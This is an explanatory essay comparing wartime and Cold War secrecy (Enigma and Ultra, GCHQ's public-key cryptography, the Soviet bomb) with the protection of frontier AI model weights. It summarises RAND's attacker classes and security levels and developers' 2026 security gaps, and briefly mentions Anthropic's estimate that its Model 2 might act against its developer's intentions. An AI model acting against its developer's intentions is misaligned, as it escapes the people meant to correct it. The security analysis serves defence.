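# Why Cold War and wartime secrecy successes may not transfer to AI model weights

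## What are model weights, and who might steal them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who has those files, the matching software and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights the public can download. The companies behind most frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, keep their weights private. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want these private weights, so protecting them has become a matter of national security as well as business.

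During the Second World War and the Cold War, some governments kept some technical secrets from capable foreign spies for years, which is a reason to hope that AI developers can protect model weights. How good a reason it is depends on what protected the older secrets and whether weights can be protected in the same way.

### From training to a file

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines those numbers with the model's weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The model's architecture sets which operations happen and in what order, but the weights determine the output, so even the best architecture produces gibberish with random weights.

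Training replaces the random values with useful ones. The developer runs a passage of text through the model and measures the error, commonly as L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If p was close to 1, L is close to zero; if p was tiny, L is large. The training software then works out, for each weight w, how L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

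w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Thousands of processors repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training, which might reward helpful answers or working code, adjust the same weights. The developer then freezes them. Serving the model, or running it to answer users' requests, reads the weights without changing them.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. In a 2024 study of weight security, RAND, an American research organisation, put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. It said this helps defenders, because very large files are harder to copy unnoticed.

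The weights hold everything that training put into the model, and computers copy files bit for bit, so a copy has the same abilities as the original when it runs on the same software. The owner still has the original and may see no sign that a second copy exists.

Weights are also where the money goes. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The prices are old, but the gap between them explains the temptation. A thief skips the training bill, and can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. (Developers had already lost control of at least one leading model through a leak when the study appeared.)

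Developers have other secrets worth stealing, including algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they looked easier to guard. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, and few employees need to read the whole file. An architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs.

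### A scale of attackers and defences

For its study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar from ordinary cybercrime, such as exploiting unpatched software or using stolen passwords. Others go through suppliers, or through people by means of bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Physical attacks range up to a military takeover of the site. The list also includes training one model on another's outputs so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. This is called distillation, and it requires no break-in.

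The breadth of the list matters more than any single entry. Good defences against hacking won't stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights, and however well one copy is protected, a thief can take a forgotten second copy from a poorly guarded server.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). They judged that eight vectors were probably beyond the three weaker classes but within reach of OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection needed to withstand it.

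| Attacker class | Typical operations | Matching level | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | SL1 | None specified |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | SL2 | None specified |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | 2 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can mount more than 100 a year | SL4 | 4 |
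| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 | 8 |

RAND's claims become more cautious as the security levels rise. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest of those services.

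The next levels demand much more. At SL3 a developer gathers its copies of the weights into a few controlled places, cuts the number of people with access, and makes the rest work through software that resists copying. SL4 shifts trust from software to hardware. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which shields data even while a processor is working on it, protects the weights in use. At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, "except for production use". That exception is large because developers earn their revenue from production use. To protect weights there, RAND recommended new devices modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a cryptographic key without letting the key leave it.

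In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. To indicate what a defender would face, it noted that the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that a remark by the FBI director implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures are crude. Marginal cost is more telling, because a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws and a staff to use them spends little extra to attack one more company.

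The upper end of the scale rests on experts' informed judgement, and the experts disagreed. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so better data may be slow to arrive, and a tally of known attacks would make states look weaker than they are.

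### Where developers stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council staff member who has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the dangers the companies describe and what they spend on security.

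Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because much of what separates one level from the next is invisible from outside, and an outsider could rate a company too high or too low. Reuters also could not verify the story, and the ratings come from unnamed people. But whether a company is slightly above or slightly below SL3 matters little for theft by states, because it still falls short of SL4, the first level that RAND designed with leading state services in mind.

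Anthropic's own statements support this. On 14 August 2026 it published a risk report with an appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises that appendix from a security practitioner's point of view. The company's protections follow ASL-3, a standard on Anthropic's own scale that is separate from RAND's level 3. They are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together novel "zero-days" (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for defending against them. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking secure, this admission is more credible than a boast would be, though it is less reliable about Anthropic's competitors than about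 Anthropic itself.

Until May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic amended a footnote and widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

Even attackers deemed "out of scope" face some defenses. Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Any of these would hinder a state as well as a criminal. How much is hard to judge, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and, as ai.rud.is observed, did not identify which six. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that the trust with the power to commission an outside review of Anthropic's report had not done so.

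Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, for three reasons. New computing sites come online with uneven security, and AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. And as developers tighten customer checks and make distillation more difficult, the legitimate routes to a model's abilities become harder to use, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

Some of the weights at stake belong to models that no customer has used. According to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report described a "Model 2" that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and other internal work and that the company had no plans to release. Keeping a model off the market removes some risks, but its weights still have to be stored on machines where employees can use them.

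### The argument from history

If developers cannot yet show that their defences would stop a leading state, the older successes take on more importance, because they suggest that a determined state does not always get what it wants. The argument for discounting them goes like this:

1. Some technical secrets withstood years of espionage by capable states.
2. Particular conditions protected each of those secrets, beyond the diligence of the people guarding it.
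3. Model weights lack some of those conditions.
4. So the successes are weak evidence that developers can keep weights from such states.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 2 and 3. An old secret may have stayed safe even without a condition that weights lack. This would be true if it had several conditions that were each enough to protect it, but not if it needed all of them. The argument can also show only that the evidence for the weights' safety is weak, not that someone will steal them. A forecast of theft has to rest on other grounds, such as the assessments of attackers and defences above.

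Five conditions are the main candidates for step 2. The first is secrecy of existence, where the adversary does not know there is anything to look for. The opposite is a known target, where the adversary knows the secret's existence, owner and value, but not its content. The second condition is the difficulty of building the thing from stolen plans, which often depends on tacit knowledge, the skill of people and teams that documents do not fully convey. The other three are limited exposure while the secret was in use, the state's control over the people who knew it, and the short time it had to last.

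The opposing argument is that weights differ from older secrets but still have some of the conditions that helped protect those secrets. A thief with the file still needs a great deal of hardware to run it at scale, and perhaps people who know how. Newer models overtake older ones, so a developer might need to protect weights for months rather than the decades for which governments once had to protect their secrets. If either point is right, theft would be less damaging than many people fear, and a defence that eventually fails could still be worth having. Developers can also recreate some of the old conditions, for instance by restricting who uses a model and where it runs, though this would reduce revenue and convenience. Both arguments can be partly right, because weights might lack one condition completely and keep another almost intact.

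## Can a secret be safe because nobody knows it exists?

Spy services have limited staff and money, so they pursue secrets they have reason to believe exist. If an adversary does not suspect that a secret exists, it will not send anyone to recruit the clerk who knows it or copy the file that holds it. Hiding a secret's existence can therefore make up for weak locks and careless guards. Britain relied on this kind of secrecy for Ultra, its wartime reading of German messages, and later for the invention of public-key cryptography.

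### What Germany knew about Enigma

German forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a portable machine whose rotors and plugboard replaced each typed letter with another. Sender and receiver had to use the same settings, called the key. German cryptographers expected the enemy to capture machines eventually and relied on the huge number of possible keys to protect the messages.

Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* traces the Allied success to Polish cryptanalysts, who worked out the Enigma machine's wiring in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France as war approached. The British continued the work at Bletchley Park and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. In March 1944, Bletchley's staff worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages and found the keys for over half.

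Ultra depended on the Germans continuing to trust Enigma, because they could have ended Ultra by changing their equipment. They did this temporarily, and unknowingly, for U-boat traffic in February 1942, when their navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on U-boats. Bletchley could not read that traffic again until December.

The Germans had good reason to doubt that Enigma was secure. Meyer's study *Der Fall WICHER*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) declassified in 2007, found that German cryptanalysts had proof of the Polish success by late 1939. After conquering Poland, the Germans caught a group of Polish codebreakers with decrypted German messages among their papers. Other papers recorded suspiciously large salaries for two mathematics students. In 1943 and 1944, two captured Polish officers confirmed that their bureau had read Enigma for years before the war.

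There were newer clues too. An Allied prisoner in North Africa mentioned a "very large joint 'park'" of British and American punched-card equipment, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody followed it up. In August 1943 a German agent in the Navy Department in Washington reported that the Allies were currently reading orders to U-boats.

Enigma stayed in service mainly because the Germans learned that the Poles had read it without learning how. The Polish bureau had strictly compartmented the secret, telling each person only what the work required. The officers who talked were too senior to know the method, and the young mathematicians who did know it had escaped or were never interrogated. German experts had to guess. They found a real weakness in the way operators sent the setting for each message, but thought that exploiting it would take a special machine or a long run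 on punched-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed work on that scale. They changed the procedure in 1940, added more plugboard connections and considered the problem solved. The Polish officers later seemed to confirm this view by saying that a sudden German change had stopped their bureau from reading Enigma.

When Allied forces turned up at one U-boat rendezvous after another in the summer of 1943, the German navy blamed radar and treason, both plausible explanations. A 1940 order from Hitler restricted secrets to those who needed them, and this compartmentation made the truth harder to see. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces' cipher office never saw the warning from Washington.

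The Allies encouraged wrong explanations for how they got their intelligence. According to Ratcliff, commanders could act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, could account for what they knew. The British also attributed many Ultra reports to "Boniface", a fictional agent inside German command offices.

Historians disagree about how completely this worked. In Ratcliff's account, German inquiries repeatedly certified Enigma as secure. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, adds that the warning from Washington led to little action. Meyer thought the Germans suspected far more than they later admitted. From 1943 they moved sensitive orders to couriers, landlines and a different cipher machine, which the Allies called Tunny and were also reading. Meyer's case seems stronger on this point because it draws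 on a captured war diary as well as post-war interviews with cryptographers who had reputations to protect. But the German measures never went far enough. A new rotor that might have defeated the codebreakers was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still thought Enigma was secure.

Meyer drew an uncomfortable lesson from this for the NSA. Allied doctrine held that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success would destroy it, yet Ultra survived several leaks. For the secrecy to fail, the Germans had to believe that the Allies were currently reading Enigma, and be sure enough to pay for replacing thousands of machines.

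### Ten thousand silent people and one spy

By 1945 nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, up from 130 staff in the codebreaking service in 1939, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). Few of them talked about it for the next thirty years, and physical security explains little of their silence. *Security at Bletchley Park*, on the blog Sigint Historian (2022), describes locked cupboards whose doors still opened wide enough for a hand to fit through. In a 1943 exercise, mock attackers removed a whole section of the perimeter fence with a spanner.

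Training did more to protect the secret. From 1942 the senior security officer, Henry Hayward, lectured every new recruit on how the secret might be lost and how to answer ordinary questions from friends and family without arousing curiosity. Recruits also signed an extract from the Official Secrets Act. A determined burglar would still have got in, but Germany did not know where to look and so had no reason to send one. News was most likely to reach Germany through gossip, which these measures were enough to stop.

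The British government worked hard to keep Ultra secret after the war. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) recounts how the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brought together Britain's intelligence chiefs, warned in July 1945 that Ultra's existence should never be revealed. Codebreakers wanted to use their methods on future enemies. They also feared that Germans would use the news to claim that they had not been fairly beaten. Officials worried that historians who compared German orders with British responses would notice how quickly the British had reacted, so they told official historians about Ultra and made them promise to disguise it. They also removed references to Ultra from memoirs.

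The effort lasted longer than the officials expected. In 1967 a Polish book described the breaking of Enigma, but it attracted little attention. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had run German naval codebreaking, still insisted that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly, arguing in part that they would surely have boasted about it.

In 1974 F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Accounts differ on whether he had permission. John P. Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* says he broke an oath he had administered to recruits, while *Ultra revelations*, a chapter on the history of early computing, says officials had relaxed their ban that spring. The book ended the German confidence that had survived so many clues. It revealed much less about the method, and a review published by the CIA complained that Winterbotham had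 hopelessly confused the extent of the success.

Moscow, however, had learned the secret during the war. John Cairncross, who translated German decrypts at Bletchley, was a Soviet spy. Station HYPO's *The Imitation Game and the Real John Cairncross* (2026), which reprints an article from an NSA in-house publication, says that he passed on decrypts of Tunny messages and that these most likely helped the Soviet army prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. The battle is less certain, because Cairncross first named Kharkov in files that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, released in January 2025 (Sigint Historian, 2025). There is no evidence that British intelligence knew at the time what he was doing.

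The decrypts mattered for a few battles, but Cairncross's disclosure of Britain's codebreaking ability had more lasting value. Sigint Historian (2022) explained in another post that the Soviets learned Britain could break high-grade German ciphers and did so with electromechanical machines. They could then estimate how well their own ciphers would stand up.

The Soviets did not need to know about Ultra to find it. They had recruited promising students at Cambridge in the 1930s, before there was much to steal, and Cairncross's Soviet controller encouraged him to join either the codebreakers or the Secret Intelligence Service. A spy inside the right organisation can find secrets that nobody knew to ask for. Hayward's lectures did little to stop Cairncross, who had joined in order to pass on information.

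### An invention that nobody had to steal

In ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, which somebody has to deliver safely. By the 1960s, the armed forces were struggling to manage huge numbers of keys. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, the successor to the Bletchley Park organisation. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that secure communication required a secret shared in advance, so nobody had an incentive to look for an alternative.

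A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed Ellis's mind. It described a scheme in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and then subtracted it, so an eavesdropper heard only the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it did not require the two parties to share a secret beforehand. Ellis realised that secure communication was possible if the recipient took part in the encryption, and in January 1970 he wrote an internal paper proving that this could work in principle.

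Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret and sends out their product, N = PQ. The sender turns the message into a number, M, and encrypts it as

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone can do this, but reversing it requires P and Q, and finding them from N alone is impractical if they are large enough.

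Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, devised a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line. They publicly agree on a base x and a modulus q. One chooses a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, and both get the same key, x^(ab) mod q. For example, if x = 5, q = 23, a = 4 and b = 3, they send 4 and 10, and both get 18. With large numbers, an eavesdropper who sees both transmissions cannot feasibly work out the key.

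GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method of key exchange. According to Ellis, the method was identical to Williamson's except that Diffie and Hellman required q to be prime. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with the method now known as RSA, which encrypts a message as C = M^e mod N. Cocks's method, devised about three years and four months earlier, is the special case in which e = N.

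The outsiders seem to have made the discovery independently. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know of GCHQ's work. The journalist Duncan Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reported that Diffie heard hints of an earlier secret discovery only in the early 1980s. Campbell also questioned the British dates, because GCHQ had published its papers on the web without providing the originals. Diffie nevertheless accepted the claim of parallel invention, and the NSA's 2021 tribute, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits the three men with the earlier discovery.

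Ellis wrote his history in 1987, but GCHQ kept it internal for another decade, according to a note quoted in the Cypherpunks mailing list's *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997). By then the methods had been public for years, so GCHQ was protecting only the fact that it had found them first.

Secrecy also slowed GCHQ down. Cocks recalled in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency seriously considered using his method but found it too expensive at the time. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British inventors also did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In one internal paper, Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. He could ask only his colleagues, whereas an academic, as Campbell observed, could have asked the best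 mathematicians in the world.

### Why ignorance protects, and how it ends

An owner can lose exclusive possession of a secret through theft or through independent discovery. Suppose that theft happens at an average rate of s times a year and discovery at a rate of r, and that both rates stay constant. The chance that the owner is still alone with the secret after T years is

e^(−(s + r)T)

Hiding a secret's existence can push the rate of theft, s, close to zero. It lowers the rate of independent discovery, r, much less, because outsiders can solve the same problem without knowing that anyone else has. If r were 0.3 a year, a made-up figure, the owner would have only about a 41% chance of still being the only one with the secret after three years, even with perfect protection against theft. GCHQ's experience fits this pattern. There is no sign that anyone stole its invention, and hiding it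 longer would not have kept it exclusive.

Once an adversary learns that the secret exists, s can jump, because the adversary can now name a target, assign people to it and keep trying after the first failures. The German navy's study of its own Enigma security is a small example. The navy waited until 1944 to assign the work to a young lieutenant, Frowein. Meyer reports that within a few months he had shown how to recover a key from just 50 letters of correctly guessed text. The navy ordered new rotors, but too late to matter.

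Disclosure can also raise r. Ellis had thought the problem impossible, and started looking for a solution only after the Bell report persuaded him that one might exist. A public announcement that someone has succeeded gives every competent researcher who hears it the same reason to look, even if it contains no technical detail.

Once an adversary learns that a secret exists, nobody can make them forget it. Stronger defences can still slow an adversary who knows what they protect, but an owner who has relied on the adversary's ignorance may have to build them in a hurry, just when the attacks begin. Bletchley Park would have been in this position if Germany had become certain of what went on there and had agents in Britain able to act on it.

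German disbelief, as well as secrecy, protected Ultra, but AI developers should not expect the same advantage. To accept that the Allies were reading Enigma, German cryptographers had to admit that their own machine had failed and that a few young Poles had beaten them. A foreign intelligence service that hears about a powerful American model has no comparable reason to doubt that it exists.

### What can an AI developer still hide?

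The existence of a released AI model is public. Its developer advertises it by name and publishes its test scores, and customers pay to use it. A foreign intelligence service therefore knows which company to attack and roughly what the weights can do. It might not know which building or server holds each copy, or which employees can approve access. Hiding those details is worthwhile because it makes a thief spend time searching, but a thief can search for them methodically.

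Unreleased models seem better suited to this kind of secrecy. The public learned of Anthropic's Model 2 only from the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model it then offered. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Outsiders could have guessed that such models existed, since a developer has to train a model before selling it, but they would not have known which version was best or what staff were using it for.

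This uncertainty helps only a little. An intelligence service that has broken into Anthropic to steal Mythos 5 can look around once it is inside, much as Cairncross could at Bletchley. If employees use an unreleased model all day for coding and generating data, its name will appear throughout internal documents and software, so the attacker does not need a separate operation to discover it. To get much protection from hiding a model's existence, a developer would have to separate the model from everything that already attracts spies, including its own engineers' everyday tools, which would defeat much of the purpose of having it.

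News of internal models also gets out through people. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Such a policy would remove the public launch that makes a model a known target. But employees worried about a dangerous model have a reason to talk that most of Bletchley's staff did not have, and foreign intelligence services can read the press.

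Algorithmic insights are a better candidate, because an adversary may not know that a particular training trick exists. They can also be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who steals an insight, rather than a single model, can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, if they have the computing power and staff to do so.

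How well an insight can be hidden depends on what outsiders can observe. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a subtle training trick might leave no visible sign, but rivals easily noticed the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and could reverse-engineer it. Daily use of a model exposes still more through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

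Insights are also hard to contain. Some are small enough to explain over the telephone or at a party, and the experts thought that approaches through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker. Some of the most valuable insights are among the easiest to pass on. The study's example is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer architecture behind today's language models. The main remedy it offers is compartmentation, which at the higher security levels could involve isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Williamson's plea for a better number theorist suggests that such limits can hamper research.

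A secret can also stop being one when someone else discovers the same thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life partly by how long this takes, and they note that some advantages last only weeks while others may last years. Unlike an insight, a model's exact weights will never be rediscovered, because no rival will arrive at the same trillion numbers, but a rival doesn't need them if it can train a model that is just as good. Anyone who steals the weights may also be able to recover some of the insights that went into them, even if the weights were all they wanted.

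### Announcing a secret without giving it away

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a compromise in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. They announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first.

They had a sound reason to make a statement, because organisations need time to replace vulnerable cryptography and few will hurry without knowing why. But every capable intelligence service could also learn from the statement that there were weaknesses to find and that AI could find them. They also said that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which narrowed the search to other systems.

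If two companies separately reached such results at about the same time, a third may not be far behind, and it would not need to steal anything. Ellis's colleagues had several years before outsiders caught up. Researchers who know that a result exists and have powerful models of their own might need much less time. The withheld details could still be worth protecting for the months it takes to replace the vulnerable systems, but that work has to finish before someone else rediscovers the methods, and the announcement gave both groups a reason to start.

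### What outsiders can infer, and what the public would lose

A developer that announced nothing would still have to buy chips, draw electricity and hire people. Suppliers and utilities would know the size of its orders, neighbours could watch a data centre go up, and job advertisements can reveal what kinds of work it is expanding. This information helps an adversary judge how much computing power the company has and when a larger model might be ready. That is enough to decide that the company deserves attention, even though none of it discloses a model's weights or a new training method.

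Bletchley had similar trouble. One day in 1939, staff found a large white signboard at the gates with the organisation's new name, Government Communications Headquarters. The army later issued shoulder flashes, so soldiers labelled "Intelligence Corps" and "Royal Corps of Signals" crowded the district. These blunders did little harm, probably because Germany had few ways during the war of learning what people saw in a Buckinghamshire town. Anyone with an internet connection can read a modern AI developer's planning applications and job advertisements.

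Safety reports reveal more than any of these because they describe what a model is good at and where its owner uses it. When Anthropic named Model 2, it gave foreign intelligence services a reason to look for a specific set of weights. A security officer concerned only with theft might have left the name out.

That omission would have harmed the public. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions where it could do serious harm) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. If the company had hidden the model, outsiders would not have known that it existed or that the tests had become less informative. Legislators would not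 have known to ask about it, and independent researchers could not have challenged the company's reasoning.

A developer could instead inform a government office or a few vetted evaluators in confidence. This would preserve some oversight, though the public would have to trust people whose work it could not check. More people would also know the secret. Cairncross was a vetted insider by the standards of his day, as were the Soviet spies on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

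Hiding a model's existence seems a poor trade-off for most frontier models. It would deprive the public of information it needs while doing little to mislead a state that already assumes leading developers have something better in the laboratory. Hiding the location of the weights or the names of the people who can reach them withholds far less of what the public needs and gives an attacker more work. Britain unknowingly made the poor trade-off with Ultra, which it kept secret from the public until 1974, partly to protect its methods for use against future enemies, although the most important of those enemies had known about it since the war.

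## Why did stolen designs often fail to produce the weapon?

Secrecy did not keep the American atomic bomb from Soviet spies. Soviet intelligence knew of the Western research by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki two months later. The Soviet Union set out to copy it and tested the result in August 1949. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that the copy took slightly longer to make than the original, although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority.

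Countries that stole plans evidently still had a lot of work to do. Some of it was heavy industry, such as building reactors to make plutonium. Much of the rest required skill, which is harder to steal than documents.

### What plans leave out

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of how far nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They define explicit knowledge as information that words or symbols can express, so a stranger can get it from a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, because most cyclists could not write instructions that would teach anyone else to do it.

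A thief can copy a document with far less effort than it took to write, but still has to learn the skills needed to use it. Unless someone who has those skills teaches them in person, there is no reason to expect them to be easier for the thief to learn than they were for the people who first developed them.

The definition covers both knowledge that nobody happened to write down and knowledge that cannot be written down. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iran's uranium centrifuges kept going out of balance and destroying themselves, although the engineers had plenty of information about how to build them. Eventually they found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to wreck a machine that spins at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. A spy could have stolen the instruction to wear gloves if the documents had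 mentioned it. An experienced machinist's feel for a cut is knowledge of the second kind.

The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated both. By April 1943 the idea of the bomb was essentially worked out, and the physicist Robert Serber could explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once the factories had produced enough plutonium. An early plan called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on the job of purifying plutonium.

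Many of the extra people worked on engineering. The simplest bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another, like a shell from a gun. In 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for this design, so the reaction would start early and fizzle. It switched to implosion, in which a shell of explosive squeezes a plutonium core from all sides at once. This required casting explosives more precisely than anyone had needed to before. In 18 months of research the laboratory used more than 20,000 castings in test implosions and rejected many others as inferior.

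MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then, computer programs of up to a million lines simulated nuclear explosions, yet designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the real explosion came within 25 percent of it. They said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty to seventy people at that level. One designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but failed, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

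Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much their judgement depended on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this problem and replied that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to trust the programs. A second weakness, harder to dismiss, is that almost all the designers had worked on compact, finely tuned weapons in which small errors matter a great deal. Errors matter less in a bigger, cruder bomb, which a new nuclear state would be most likely to build first.

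### How much did spying save the Soviet Union?

The Soviet project had plenty of documents. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, mentioned about 3,000 pages of new material on top of a large earlier collection. A physicist who joined the Soviet atomic intelligence office after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

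Yuli Khariton led the design of the Soviet bomb and received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. His team had already started its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Officials questioned why Khariton needed 70 people to staff a design laboratory, but it eventually needed many times that number. Its chemical engineers had to work out how to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive, and its electrical engineers had to make the detonators fire together. In 1948 the government sent General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to take charge of the engineering because the scientists knew too little about production.

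Accounts differ on how much time the spies saved. Khariton later maintained that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". He had colleagues' reputations to defend, but his claim is plausible because a sensible team would check enemy documents before building a bomb from them. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gave espionage more credit and thought that without it the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, spying saved two or three years out of six or seven.

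These views conflict less than they seem to, because a bomb requires both a design and material. Let D be the time it takes to get a working design, M the time to make enough plutonium, and A the time for final assembly and testing. If the first two jobs run side by side, the bomb is ready after

max(D, M) + A

A stolen design shortens D, but the bomb doesn't arrive any sooner if M was already longer than D. Suppose, for illustration, that D is three years, M is three and a half years and A is six months. The bomb takes four years, even if spies cut D to one year. Holloway thought the uranium supply was the main influence on the Soviet timetable, which would make M longer than D. The Soviet Union had to find ore and build reactors and chemical plants in a country wrecked by the war.

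Intelligence could also shorten M by showing what to leave out. The Americans had pursued both uranium and plutonium because they did not know which would work. Once the Soviet leaders knew that a plutonium bomb was possible, they could concentrate on plutonium and leave uranium separation for later. Fuchs was only partly responsible for this, because some of the most useful information about the bomb was public from August 1945. The attack on Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible, and the US government then published the Smyth Report, an official history that disclosed both materials.

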